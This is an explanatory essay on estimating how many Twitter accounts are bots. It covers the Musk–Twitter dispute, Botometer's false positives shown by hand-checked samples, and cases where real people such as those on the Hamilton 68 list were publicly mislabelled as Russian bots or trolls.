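All these problems came up in the legal dispute over Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. In April 2022 he agreed to buy the company for $44 billion. On 13 May he tweeted that the purchase was on hold until he had details on whether bots were less than 5% of users, as Twitter said. A few days later he told a conference that the figure was 20%, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Spam Frustration Was 'Confusing' to Ex-Twitter Executives* (2026). In July he tried to cancel the deal, and Twitter sued to make him complete it.

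*Twitter v. Musk* (2022), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, prints Musk's claims and Twitter's replies paragraph by paragraph. Two firms that worked for Musk, CounterAction and Cyabra, later released their own figures, which appear in SecurityWeek's *Musk Now Gets Chance to Defeat Twitter's Many Fake Accounts* and in a CNN report by Duffy and Fung, *Elon Musk commissioned this bot analysis in his fight with Twitter*.

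| Who | Estimate | Share of what | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Under 5% | Monetizable daily active users (mDAU) | Human reviewers judged about 9,000 randomly chosen accounts a quarter |
| Musk's lawyers | 33% | "Visible" accounts, which post, repost or like | Botometer, threshold not stated |
| Musk's lawyers | At least 10% | mDAU | 33% of the 30% of mDAU that were visible |
| CounterAction | 10% to 14.2% | Monetizable accounts | Analysis of the data feed Twitter gave Musk |
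| Cyabra | 11% | All users | Software that looks for behaviour unlike a human's |

Twitter's mDAU were the accounts that logged in on a given day through its website, an app that could show ads, or a paid product. Twitter also took its sample after its filters had removed the spam they could catch, so a low figure was to be expected.

Musk mocked Twitter for sampling only 100 accounts a day. Twitter correctly replied that his objection was an elementary statistical error. If 5% of 9,000 randomly chosen accounts, or 90 days of samples, are fake, the margin of error is less than half a percentage point, however many users the platform has. The reviewers' mistakes matter far more. If they missed half of the fakes and never misjudged a real user, a measured 5% would mean a true 10%. The true figure would be about 3% if they caught every fake but misjudged 2% of real users. Twitter had more than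 one reviewer look at each account, which catches slips but not errors that the reviewers share. The reviewers could also see private data such as IP addresses and phone numbers, which should have made them better than outsiders. But Fortune (2022) reported that Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged that the company had "no appetite to properly measure the prevalence of bots".

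Musk's figure had more serious problems. His lawyers assumed, generously to Twitter, that every account that only read Twitter was genuine, and so converted 33% of visible accounts into a minimum of 10% of mDAU. Fortune reported that, by his analysis, a third of all users might be bots, three times the minimum claimed in the filing. Twitter objected that the data feed also included many accounts outside mDAU. This is a strong objection, because a program can post through Twitter's API without ever opening the website or app, and so wouldn't count toward mDAU. If many of the flagged accounts were like this, multiplying by 30% would overstate the fakes among mDAU.

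Twitter also complained that Botometer checks for automation, not spam, so it can flag permitted bots such as those that report earthquakes. Its other complaint was that Musk's side had not said what score counted as a bot. Botometer had recently given Musk's own account 4 out of 5. Kai-Cheng Yang, who maintained the tool, told the BBC that the 33% "doesn't mean anything", according to SLPI's *Doubts cast over Elon Musk’s Twitter bot claims*.

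The Rogan–Gladen correction shows how much the result depends on the undisclosed threshold. In the 2017 paper, Botometer's makers measured a false positive rate of 15% and a miss rate of 11% at the best-performing threshold, according to Emilio Ferrara's *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022). Those rates reduce the 33% flagged to (33 − 15) / (89 − 15), or about 24% of visible accounts, and Musk's floor from 10% to about 7% of mDAU. That would still contradict Twitter. But if Botometer had wrongly flagged 22% of real people, the floor would be 5% and the contradiction would disappear. With the error rates from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full collection at a threshold of 0.76, the corrected figure is 174%, which is impossible, so either Musk's analysts used a lower threshold or those rates didn't apply to their data. The filing didn't disclose enough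 to choose between these answers.

In September 2022 Twitter's lawyer told the court that two data scientists working for Musk had put the share of fake accounts in early July at 5.3% and 11% (Reuters, *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims*, 2022). Twitter presented these estimates as proof against Musk's claim that the share was "wildly higher" than 5%. Duffy and Fung reported that the 11% estimate, from Cyabra, referred to Twitter's total user base, so it doesn't show that the figure for monetizable daily active users (mDAU) was wrong.

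The independent experts also had ties to the two sides. Ferrara, who had helped to write the 2017 paper, prepared some 350 pages of analysis and supporting documents for Musk's side, which remained confidential. Ferrara's published survey puts the share of accounts that engage in spam between about 9% and 21%, with an average of 12.5%, but the studies it averages measured different things. SecurityWeek reported that Twitter had consulted Filippo Menczer, one of Botometer's makers, who guessed that the problem was "not as bad as Musk said and not as good as Twitter claimed". Menczer's team had already argued in Nieman Lab (2022) that people were using "fake accounts", "spam accounts" and "bots" as if they meant the same thing, and that arguing about the accuracy of the percentage might miss the point.

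The percentage of accounts that are bots matters to anyone a detector flags. If 5% of the accounts checked by a detector with the 2017 error rates are bots, about three in four of those it flags belong to real people. If 20% are bots, about two in five do. Someone who believed Musk's figure would therefore trust a flag much more than someone who believed Twitter's.

Musk dropped his challenge two weeks before the trial and completed the purchase in October 2022, so the court never ruled on the number. Twitter's former shareholders then sued him over the tweets. On 20 March 2026 a jury found him liable for defrauding them, and in July the judge, Charles Breyer, upheld the verdict for the 13 May tweet but not for one from 17 May, according to Claims Journal's *Elon Musk's Bid to Set Aside Twitter Fraud Verdict Rejected* (2026). Breyer wrote that a jury could conclude that Musk wanted to get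 out of the deal and had "used bots as a pretext". Musk appealed in November, arguing that the investors had not shown that anything false in the tweet caused Twitter's share price to fall, according to The News International's *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court* (2026).

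## Were the bots in published studies real people?

In the studies whose flagged accounts someone has checked by hand, nearly all the "bots" were people. Florian Gallwitz, a computer scientist in Nuremberg, and Michael Kreil, a data journalist, did most of this checking. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* they concluded that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Cresci and colleagues, including two of Botometer's makers, replied that the pair had condemned the field after testing only one tool, partly by unfair means. They were right that testing one tool doesn't justify condemning the field, but their objections to the account checks were mostly wrong.

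### Three disputed counts

Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social bots distort the 2016 U.S. Presidential election online discussion*, collected 20.7 million tweets from about 2.8 million accounts in the weeks before the vote. They estimated that nearly 15% of the accounts, about 400,000, were likely bots, and that these had posted 19% of the tweets. Because Twitter limited data requests, they ran Botometer on only the 50,000 most active accounts. They found 7,183 above the midpoint of the scale and assumed that the rest contained bots in about the same proportion. But the most active 2% don't represent the other accounts well, because Botometer scores depend partly on how much an account posts, and heavy posting raises them.

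The paper's abstract refers to users who "may not be human", but USC Viterbi, the engineering school at Ferrara's university, announced in a press release that "robots, rather than people" had produced 3.8 million tweets.

In *Social Bots in Election Campaigns*, Keller and Klinger (2019) ran Botometer on about 838,000 followers of seven German parties during the 2017 campaign and classified 9.9% as bots, which would be about 83,000 accounts. Before the campaign, the share was 7.1% of about 639,000 followers.

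Pew Research Center's *Bots in the Twittersphere* (2018) counted links instead of accounts and attributed 66% of 1.2 million tweeted links to suspected bots. Pew did more checking than the other two teams. Its staff judged 100 random accounts by eye and looked for the threshold that best matched their verdicts. At that threshold, 82% of the flagged accounts had looked automated to the staff. On 206 accounts that outside researchers had labelled, no threshold was more than about 78% accurate.

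Pew also found that Twitter had suspended flagged accounts 4.6 times as often as the others. This is limited evidence that the flags were informative. Pew's figures imply that it flagged about 60,000 of its 140,545 accounts and that Twitter had suspended about 9% of the flagged ones. Twitter also suspends people for many things besides automation.

Some readers ran their own accounts through Botometer and scored above Pew's threshold. Stefan Wojcik, who co-wrote the study, answered in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* that the threshold was chosen to estimate the overall role of bots, not to judge particular accounts. This is a reasonable defence of a total, since false alarms and missed bots partly cancel out, but it is weaker for a total of links, because some accounts post far more links than others. Wrongly flagging someone who constantly shares news adds far more to the bots' share of links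 than wrongly flagging an occasional user.

### Scoring people who are certainly people

In June 2019 the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* published Gallwitz and Kreil's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*. They ran Botometer on lists of accounts that certainly belonged to humans and counted any account scoring above the midpoint as a bot. It flagged 60 of 515 members of the German parliament (12%), 7 of 68 Nobel laureates (10%) and 33% of 396 employees of the German Press Agency (dpa). They also wrote to the three highest-scoring followers of a Berlin research institute, all of whom scored 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5. All three replied, and they were a professor in Israel, a scientist in England and a publisher's reader in Germany.

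In their 2022 paper, Botometer also flagged 14% of a list of female directors and 22% of UN Women staff as bots. It missed 61% of the real bots in a catalogue called Botwiki.

Cresci and colleagues object that public figures don't represent ordinary users. Social media teams typically manage their accounts, so a test on them could make a detector look better or worse than it is. This is a valid objection to quoting 12% as a general error rate, and Gallwitz and Kreil had said much the same, noting that lists of known humans can't show how reliable Botometer is in practice. But it does little to explain the results for a list of several hundred press agency employees, few of whom can have had a team posting for them.

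Testing a bot detector on famous people may make it look more accurate than it is for ordinary users, whose accounts would not have been specially added to its training data. Botometer's training data included celebrities as examples of humans, and Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that its makers had also added members of Congress by May 2019, when its false alarms about them almost disappeared.

Still, the parliamentarians flagged as bots don't explain Keller and Klinger's result, although the newspaper article suggested they might. At the much higher threshold Keller and Klinger used, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that only about 5% of German members of parliament were flagged.

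Kreil (2019) tested a cruder method the same way. A team at the Oxford Internet Institute had counted accounts as highly automated if they posted at least fifty times a day with election hashtags. A rule of fifty tweets a day would count Daisy Fields, the nurse who reposts by hand eighty times a day, as a bot, along with the novelist Cory Doctorow, at 142 tweets a day, and Johannes Kahrs, a member of the German parliament who sometimes reached 300. Kreil found that 1.46% of about 307,000 Twitter-verified accounts averaged fifty tweets a day, whereas the Oxford team had found only 0.11% among accounts tweeting about the US election.

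The percentages are weaker evidence than the examples, because Kreil counted all the verified accounts' tweets, while the Oxford rule applied only to tweets with the hashtags. Many verified accounts also belong to news outlets, which may well post automatically.

Kreil's page also shows a discrepancy in the election research. The Oxford team and Bessi and Ferrara attributed similar shares of election tweets to bots, 18% and 19%. But the Oxford team classed 0.1% of accounts as bots, while Bessi and Ferrara classed nearly 15% as bots. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought that two independent methods agreed.

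### Going through the lists

The better test is to look at the accounts that a study counted as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil asked several research teams for their lists and received one. Keller had sent them four examples of social bots from the German study. All four accounts belonged to German businesses and had nothing to do with politics.

In May 2019 they repeated Keller and Klinger's study. They downloaded the followers of the same seven parties, kept the 521,991 accounts that had tweeted at least once, and applied the same threshold. Botometer flagged 51.8% of them, five times the share Keller and Klinger had reported. They sorted the flagged accounts by score and took every 2,500th, for a sample of 109. Then they read each account's posts and its exchanges with others, and checked when it posted and from which apps.

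Gallwitz and Kreil found no bots among the accounts they checked. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted exactly once, and many others had been silent for months or years. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account in 2017 and never got an answer. Six people had posted through mobile games, which reward players for tweeting their progress. Gallwitz and Kreil could also reproduce the error at will, because any new account that sent a single tweet got a bot score near the maximum.

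Only Adam Dunn's team, which had studied vaccine-critical tweets in the United States, shared its list. The team had scored 5.1 million accounts and counted 197,971 as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th of those, 132 in all, and found that 11 no longer existed. They judged that 116 of the remaining 121 belonged to people or organisations and showed no automation. These included a paediatrician in California, a trauma surgeon, an economist at the RAND Corporation and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two had merely reposted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations".

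The other five did use some automation, such as a Dutch feed of research jobs and a hospital doctor's scheduling service. None was spreading claims against vaccines.

Gallwitz and Kreil also cite two teams that checked Botometer's output before relying on it. In a study of tweets about masks, He and colleagues inspected 500 random accounts. Poddar and colleagues, studying attitudes to Covid vaccines, inspected the accounts Botometer had flagged in a sample of 675.

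| Accounts scored | Share that Botometer flagged | Flagged accounts inspected | Of these, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 521,991 followers of German parties | 51.8% | 109 | 0 |
| 5.1 million that tweeted about vaccines (Dunn) | 3.9% | 121 | 5 |
| 500 that tweeted about masks (He) | 5.8% | 29 | 0 |
| 675 that tweeted about Covid vaccines (Poddar) | 10.1% | 68 | 1 |

That makes 6 automated accounts out of 327. In Dunn's data, Botometer wrongly flagged only about 3.7% of the real people it scored, but it was still wrong about 96% of the accounts it flagged, because so few accounts were automated. It did much worse on the German followers, flagging about half of the real people, which is no better than tossing a coin.

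Dunn and colleagues concluded that bots played only a limited part in spreading vaccine-critical tweets. That conclusion is stronger if nearly all the accounts they classified as bots were real people.

### What hand inspection can show

If a doctor's name, photograph and hospital web page all match, an inspector has good evidence that the account belongs to a real person. But an account with one tweet from 2017 gives the inspector almost nothing to check. It could belong to someone who gave up on Twitter, or it could be a fake follower, which vendors sell to inflate follower counts and which rarely posts. People are also bad at spotting well-made bots, and identified them only 24% of the time in an experiment Cresci described.

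We can calculate how much that matters. If the inspectors never missed a bot, finding none in 109 accounts means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of the flagged followers were bots. If they missed bots as often as the people in that experiment did, the limit rises to about 11%. Either way, roughly nine in ten or more of the flagged accounts belonged to people. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess is that no social bots followed the parties, but a sample of 109 can't establish that, particularly as they never inspected the accounts that Botometer had classed as human.

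The German sample is harder to interpret because it came from the new list of 270,572 flagged accounts, not from the original 83,000. Even if all the original accounts still existed and were flagged again, they would make up less than a third of the new list, and any bots Twitter had removed since the election would be missing from it. The check therefore shows how Botometer classified German party followers in 2019. It makes the 2017 figure very hard to believe, but it does not show which of the accounts flagged in 2017 were real people. Keller and Klinger could have settled the question by publishing their list.

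Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their criteria as they went along, published no rubric, and either ignored suspended accounts or counted them as human, depending on the analysis. These objections are fair, as is the one about partly automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil were also hardly neutral, having called social bots a fairy tale before they inspected the accounts.

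The doubtful cases don't change the result much. If all 11 missing accounts in the vaccine sample were bots and all five automated ones counted as bots, that would make 16 bots out of 132, and 88% of the flagged accounts would still belong to people. In the German sample, counting the six game players and the two accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil describe as cross-posting from other platforms would give 8 bots out of 109.

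The definition does matter for the claim that nobody has ever found a social bot. In a written statement, *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“*, Gallwitz (2020) counted an account as a social bot only if it interacts with users automatically, pretends to be a real person and tries to influence opinion. In 2018, BuzzFeed had uncovered about 70 fake Twitter accounts praising homeopathy, probably run by a single operator. Gallwitz did not consider these social bots because they had apparently never interacted automatically with real users. Most people who worry about bots would still want to know about those accounts.

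Part of his argument is also out of date. He argued that a program able to hold a political conversation was far beyond the technology of 2020, citing Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot that had taken 13 years and 350,000 lines of code and could still be recognised as a program after one searching question. Language models can now hold such conversations. The 42,000 accounts that X removed in July 2026 for automating their replies with chatbots meet at least the first of his conditions.

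### Do known botnets answer the charge?

Cresci and colleagues point to studies that exposed harmful campaigns. Platforms used some academic detectors to remove large numbers of malicious accounts, and removed others after researchers reported them. Studies of cryptocurrency and stock manipulation flagged accounts that platforms later removed independently. The US Securities and Exchange Commission warned investors in 2014 about manipulation through social media, following research on social bots.

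All this shows that bots exist. Kreil also wrote that they exist, but that there was no evidence of large numbers of them or of any effect on elections. Gallwitz (2021), in *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, likewise said only that the alleged bots in the studies were "almost exclusively normal people".

The examples don't refute that narrower claim. A takedown shows that some flagged accounts broke a platform's rules, but not what share did, which is the figure the studies reported. It also doesn't show that the accounts were automated, since platforms remove trolls and fake personas run by hand. Only removals that platforms decided on without seeing the research count as independent confirmation. A detector that finds groups of accounts reposting in lockstep can succeed even if Botometer fails on a party's dormant followers. Cresci and colleagues likewise insist that detectors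 differ and that none catches every type of bot. This undermines the verdict that the whole field is flawed, but it doesn't support the three disputed counts.

They also describe the 2022 paper as challenging Botometer on "a small dataset of public figures' accounts". That leaves out the paper's two main experiments, which used accounts that Botometer had flagged.

The argument that researchers have tested Botometer thoroughly is weaker still. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* repeats the statement by Botometer's makers that the tool "has been extensively validated in the field". The evidence offered is a list of studies that used Botometer, including Keller and Klinger's, but using a tool many times does not show that it is accurate.

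The two sides nearly agree on how researchers should work. Cresci and colleagues say that bot detection is far from solved, and they want researchers to check a subset of the labels by hand, try several thresholds and share their data. *Botometer 101* (2022), the team's guide for social scientists, cautions that scores are less reliable for inactive accounts, though it also accuses critics of cherry-picking their examples. Yang and colleagues say that the best way to handle accounts unlike the training data is to label a batch of them and train a new classifier, but they concede that this is often not feasible and suggest an existing tool such as Botometer as the next best option. By these standards, the followers Keller and Klinger studied, many of them probably dormant, were close to the worst possible choice. But their study came before this advice, and before the warning about inactive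 accounts appeared on Botometer's website.

The sceptics' theoretical argument goes further than their practical one, and it goes too far. Gallwitz and Kreil call the usual method circular because choosing the right threshold requires knowing how common bots are, which is what the study is meant to find out. A researcher who expects many bots picks a low threshold and finds many. In their own German data, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the share of "bots" from 52% to 67%. They add that even the 15% base rate built into CAP, the Botometer score that allows for how common bots are, came from an earlier version of Botometer.

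These problems are a good reason to distrust an unchecked count, but they don't justify the conclusion that counting is impossible. The Rogan–Gladen correction works at any threshold, and a researcher can estimate the error rates it needs by inspecting a sample of flagged and unflagged accounts. Pew did part of this by fitting its threshold to hand-labelled accounts.

### A count from 2026

Researchers still classify accounts that score above a threshold as bots. In *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination by Bots and Humans*, Karami, Kordzadeh and Harn (2026) asked whether Twitter's measures against misinformation had deterred the accounts that spread false claims about cancer. They collected tweets from 2011 to 2021 that supported any of 81 debunked claims, for instance that marijuana cures cancer, and used Botometer to divide the accounts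 behind them into bots and people.

The study cites Gallwitz and Kreil on the risk of false positives at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5, and notes that a higher threshold may miss bots. It therefore repeats the calculation at every threshold from 2.5 to 4, in steps of 0.1, and averages the results. By this method, 48.5% of the users were bots, and they produced 59.1% of the activity.

Averaging the results from sixteen thresholds does not remove false positives. An account that scores 3.2 counts as a bot at eight of them, so it enters the total as half a bot and half a person. The average is right only if the people wrongly flagged at the low thresholds happen to balance the bots missed at the high ones. Karami and colleagues had a second coder check 100 of their labels for tweets, but describe no such check for accounts. Their figure is also higher than any in their own review of earlier research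 on health misinformation, where the prevalence of bots ranged from 0.86% to 45%.

Their main finding depends on these labels. They report that the number of bots fell by 84% after Twitter stepped up removals in 2017, by 87% after it began hiding suspicious accounts and content in 2018, and by 72% after it began adding warnings and context in 2020, while the number of people did not change significantly.

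But Botometer could score only two-thirds of the accounts. Twitter had already suspended 14%, and another 13% no longer existed. The accounts most likely to have been real bots had therefore dropped out before the count, so this study of Twitter's enforcement counted as "bots" only accounts that Twitter had not suspended.

Botometer tends to give dormant accounts high scores, which could explain the rest of the difference between the early and later years. Someone who tweeted about a miracle cure in 2013 and then lost interest in Twitter is more likely to get a high score than someone who was still tweeting in 2021. The early years would then seem full of bots and the later years nearly free of them, even if Twitter had done nothing. Reading a hundred or so of the flagged accounts from each period would show whether this happened.

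## Which real people have been publicly misidentified?

People whom researchers miscount as bots rarely find out, because the studies publish totals without names. In at least four cases, though, real people learned of the accusation and responded. Their accusers were a think tank, Twitter, the British government and an Israeli watchdog group.

### Hamilton 68

On 2 August 2017 the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund, launched a website called Hamilton 68. It followed 600 Twitter accounts that its makers had linked to Russian influence and charted the hashtags, topics and links they posted. J.M. Berger, one of the makers, expressed "very high confidence" that the accounts were spreading Russian disinformation, according to Reuters' *This New Website Aims to Track Russian-Backed Propaganda on Twitter* (2017). Berger added that not everyone on the list was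 necessarily "getting a paycheck from the Kremlin".

The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* explains how the makers chose the accounts. They drew on three networks:

- people who spread disinformation in step with RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets, and the accounts around them;
- followers of users who openly supported Russia;
- accounts that seemed to use automation to boost others linked to Russian influence operations.

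Each network contained thousands of accounts, so the makers scored them. One score, which they called "in-groupness", compared an account's interactions inside the network with those outside it. A high score meant the account resembled the ones the makers had started from.

These scores depend on whom an account interacts with, not on who runs it. Suppose Daisy Fields's party opposed Western air strikes in Syria, as Russia did. If she spent her days reposting and replying to other opponents of the strikes, many of whom also supported Russia, she could get a high score without automation, a false identity or a hidden sponsor.

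The makers estimated that the list was at least 98% accurate, so up to 12 accounts might not be "relevant". But they counted an account as relevant if its owner had come under the influence of pro-Russian users and was very active in amplifying Russian media themes, even if the owner did so unknowingly. Daisy would be a correct entry by that standard. The 98% figure therefore does not measure how many of the accounts were Russian, paid or automated.

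The makers kept the list secret. They said the accounts would change their behaviour if exposed, and that they did not want to attribute even one account wrongly in public.

Reporters and politicians often cited the dashboard. *Mother Jones* alone ran at least 14 stories based on it, including one that began "Here's what Russian trolls are promoting today", according to Matt Taibbi's Racket News investigation *Move Over, Jayson Blair*. In early 2018 the hashtag #ReleaseTheMemo spread among people who wanted Congress to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. Two senior Democrats, Adam Schiff and Dianne Feinstein, wrote that accounts linked to Russian influence operations had helped spread the hashtag. Senator Richard Blumenthal blamed "Russian agents". The Washington Times (2023) reported that, before he said this, a Twitter employee had told his office that the company didn't "believe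 these are bots".

In late 2017, Twitter staff worked out which accounts were on the dashboard's list from the data requests it sent to Twitter. Of the 644 accounts, only 36 (5.6%) had registered in Russia, and many of those were connected with RT. Between a fifth and a third of the 644 were spammy or barely active. The largest group was "legitimate people", mostly in the United States, Canada and Britain. The staff concluded that the accounts were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots". Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of trust and safety, wanted to threaten to publish the list if the dashboard's makers would not. Colleagues advised against a public fight, so Twitter only warned reporters off the record.

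The people on the list learned about it in January 2023, when Taibbi began to contact them. Elon Musk had given him access to Twitter's internal documents. One of the people he contacted, a 73-year-old who winters in Florida, asked him, "how could I be a Russian bot?" Others included Dave Shestokas, a Chicago lawyer who had written a book about the US Constitution; Joe Lauria, the editor of the left-leaning site Consortium News; and Sonia Monsour, who had lived through the Lebanese civil war as a child.

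Twitter's staff noted that 86% of the accounts were English-language, but this is weak evidence that they were genuine, because the list's makers had set out to find accounts that addressed Americans. The country of registration is a little more useful, though a Russian operator can register through a foreign connection. Twitter's judgement that most of the accounts belonged to legitimate people is more persuasive, because the company could see private data. However, Taibbi published only excerpts from the review, and he acknowledges in his Twitter thread, also titled *Move Over, Jayson Blair* (2023), that a third party ran the document searches and may have missed material. The interviews show that real people were on the list, and the review makes it likely that they were the majority.

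### The makers' reply

Taibbi had written to the Alliance and the German Marshall Fund days before publishing and got no answer, according to Racket News' *Responding to Hamilton 68*. Once the story was out, the Alliance for Securing Democracy published a fact sheet that answered the charges one by one:

- **Bots.** The team had selected accounts for engaging with content from Russian media and influence operations, and never on the basis that they were "Russian bots".
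- **Real Americans.** Some were on the list because they belonged to networks that promoted or engaged with Russian propaganda, "wittingly or unwittingly". Some of the people Taibbi named had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often reposted.
- **Misleading reporters.** Staff had repeatedly corrected misreadings, including a claim that a hashtag supporting the Fox News host Laura Ingraham came from Russia.
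- **Treating conservative talk as Russian.** Almost every day the accounts' most used hashtags and phrases concerned Ukraine, Russia and Syria, and RT was the site they linked to most in tweets about Syria and Ukraine.
- **#ReleaseTheMemo.** Data that Twitter released a year later showed more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts it had tied to foreign information operations.
- **Twitter's contempt.** The Alliance disputed that the project was a "scam" and described its debates with Roth's team as frank and constructive. Those debates were one reason it closed the dashboard in December 2018.
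- **Tulsi Gabbard.** Taibbi wrote that the dashboard had fed stories against her presidential campaign, but it had closed long before the 2020 primaries.
- **A blacklist.** The team had never shared the names in a way that anyone could use to silence the people on the list.

Most of the dispute concerns the first two points, and the makers' original wording partly supports their side. On launch day, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Hamilton 68* said that some of the accounts belonged to users who repeated Russian themes "on their own initiative". In 2018 the German Marshall Fund's *How to Interpret the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* added that some were "real users" and that many were not in Russia. Taibbi ignores these statements when he calls the whole project a lie.

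But the dashboard's charts based on the 600 accounts originally appeared under the heading "Content Tweeted by Bots and Trolls", as Racket News' *Hamilton 68* found in an archived copy. Code and Dagger's *New Tool Tracks Alleged Russian Information Ops in Near-Real Time* quotes the makers as saying the charts showed "the themes that Vladimir Putin is promoting to Americans". Yet by the makers' own account, other people had probably created most of the content, and some of it was there only because it was popular. A reporter who wrote that Russian bots and trolls were pushing a hashtag was close to repeating the heading. That heading is hard to reconcile with the claim in the 2018 clarification that the dashboard "does not 'track bots'".

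The makers also contradicted themselves about whether they had checked the accounts. In 2017 they wrote that they had "manually reviewed the final list", and they partly based the 98% figure on this review. In 2023 they wrote that they "did not individually review or verify all accounts". Taibbi took this to mean that nobody had looked at the list, which doesn't follow. They may have skimmed it for obvious mistakes, or added accounts later without checking them. Either way, the 98% figure has less support than it appeared to have in 2017.

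The fact sheet's figures are not evidence against the charges. The stories that upset Twitter's staff were about American politics, so it is irrelevant that RT may well have been the most linked site in tweets about Syria. And 5,000 mentions of #ReleaseTheMemo mean little without the total number of mentions. The Alliance itself concluded at the time that Russian-linked accounts made up "a very, very small percentage" of the activity.

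Clint Watts, a former FBI agent who helped create the Hamilton 68 dashboard, told BuzzFeed in February 2018, "I'm not convinced on this bot thing". In *Why there's an uproar over 'Russian' tracking board Hamilton 68*, Covucci acknowledged that the Daily Dot, which published the article, had run three stories based on the dashboard. The makers corrected the design in its successor, Hamilton 2.0, which follows only official and state-backed accounts, whose names it can publish, and carries a warning not to assume that everything on it is linked to state propaganda. They still would not say who had been on the old list.

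### An American among the Russian trolls

In the autumn of 2017, Twitter gave Congress a list of about 2,750 suspended accounts that it believed were linked to the Internet Research Agency, the Russian troll company. The House intelligence committee published the list. When journalists asked about the evidence, Twitter gave few details, saying only that it was "confident in the methodology".

One of the accounts, @RobbyDelaware, belonged to Robert Delaware, an American born in California. Motherboard (2017) confirmed this from his Facebook account and his emails with Twitter. He had moved to the country of Georgia in 2010 and worked there as an actor and English teacher. He tweeted mainly about books, films and television, and his account was the oldest on the list.

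Delaware suggested two reasons for the mistake. He had tweeted for nearly seven years from Georgia, which borders Russia. He had also used the hashtag #ColumbianChemicals in September 2014, when Russian trolls used it to spread a false story about an explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana. He had suspected a hoax and tweeted at the Department of Homeland Security, asking it to investigate. Adrian Chen, the journalist who later traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, confirmed that Delaware had been in touch with him about it. Twitter never said whether either guess was right. The second is plausible, because people who debunk a hoax often use its hashtag.

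Twitter had suspended him on 17 October. He opened a support case and, after reading that Twitter had no human customer support, copied in the company's advertising and jobs addresses, without success. Days after Motherboard's story, Twitter restored the account and told him that the spam label had been a mistake, according to Motherboard's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*. That mistake could explain the suspension, but not why his name was on a list of suspected Russian trolls. Twitter declined to say whether it would amend the list it had sent to Congress.

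Delaware guessed that he was "the only actual human" on the list, although the Agency's trolls were human too. With one known error in 2,750, the list could have been very accurate, or nobody may have checked it properly.

Twitter later found a different mistake in its public database of more than 3,000 accounts linked to the Agency. Bloomberg's *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) reported that Twitter removed 228 of them in February 2019 because it now believed a separate trolling network in Venezuela had run them. Twitter had linked them to Russia partly because they had signed up through the same obscure phone provider as the Russian accounts. It still considered them inauthentic, so they are not false alarms about real people.

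Because of the error, the Senate Intelligence Committee displayed a chart showing a surge of Russian activity in 2017 that had actually come from the Venezuelan accounts, and Bloomberg published an analysis of the surge. Researchers at Clemson University could work out what had gone wrong because Twitter had made its data public and they had kept their own copy of the trolls' output.

### Ian56

In April 2018 British officials briefed selected journalists on Russian disinformation about the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury and a chemical attack in Syria. They named two Twitter accounts, which some newspapers called bots. The Guardian's *Russia spread fake news via Twitter bots after Salisbury poisoning* (2018) reported that propaganda from Russia-based accounts had risen by up to 4,000%. Its examples were @Ian56789, which had posted 100 times a day, and @Partisangirl,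 which had posted 2,300 times in 12 days (about 190 a day).

Specialists had already examined the first account, Ian56. An earlier article in *Disinfo News*, from the US government-funded broadcaster Voice of America, concluded that Ian56 was apparently "not a real person" but a Russian troll's invention. The account used a picture of the model David Gandy, mixed British and American spelling, capitalised words oddly and took the Kremlin's side on almost everything. Its owner claimed to be a Briton who had voted for Ron Paul in an American presidential election. "It ticks all the right boxes," said Ben Nimmo of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The lab's own guide, *#TrollTracker* (2018), warned that people were calling others Russian trolls "often with the flimsiest of evidence".

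The day after the Guardian's article, Sky News interviewed a British man who gave his name as Ian. He had proved he controlled the Ian56 account by sending the broadcaster a code in a direct message. The woman behind @Partisangirl, whose account Twitter had already verified, posted a video of herself saying she was human. Nimmo told VOA that Ian56 was a pro-Kremlin troll but "Not, as I suspected, a troll factory account".

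Unlike the newspapers, the specialists never thought that Ian56 was software. Their evidence showed that the owner was hiding behind someone else's photograph and agreed with the Kremlin, but it didn't show that anyone in Russia employed him. A British man who follows American politics closely might well mix British and American spellings. Both accounts belonged to real people, but neither was reliable. Channel 4's *How Twitter users were wrongly labelled as Russian bots* found that both had spread conspiracy theories, including a claim by Ian56 that Zionists had funded Hitler.

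Government sources confirmed to Channel 4 that the accounts were not bots, and insisted that they had never called them automated, only suspicious and part of a broader disinformation campaign. On 27 April the Guardian replaced "bot" with "account" where it described the two. But its headline still referred to "Twitter bots", and the article still included both accounts as examples of Russia's campaign.

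### Netanyahu's supporters

On 1 April 2019, eight days before an Israeli election, Noam Rotem and Yuval Adam of the Big Bots Project reported finding a network of accounts that promoted Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his Likud party. They counted 154 accounts with fake names and suspected another 400 of being fake. Part of their evidence was a jump in activity. Ynet's *An army of fake social media in the service of Netanyahu* (2019) gives the example of an account run by "Moshe", which posted 16 tweets in the first three months of 2018 and 2,856 in the same months of 2019. That is about 32 a day, less than half of Daisy's 80, and real supporters also post more as an election approaches.

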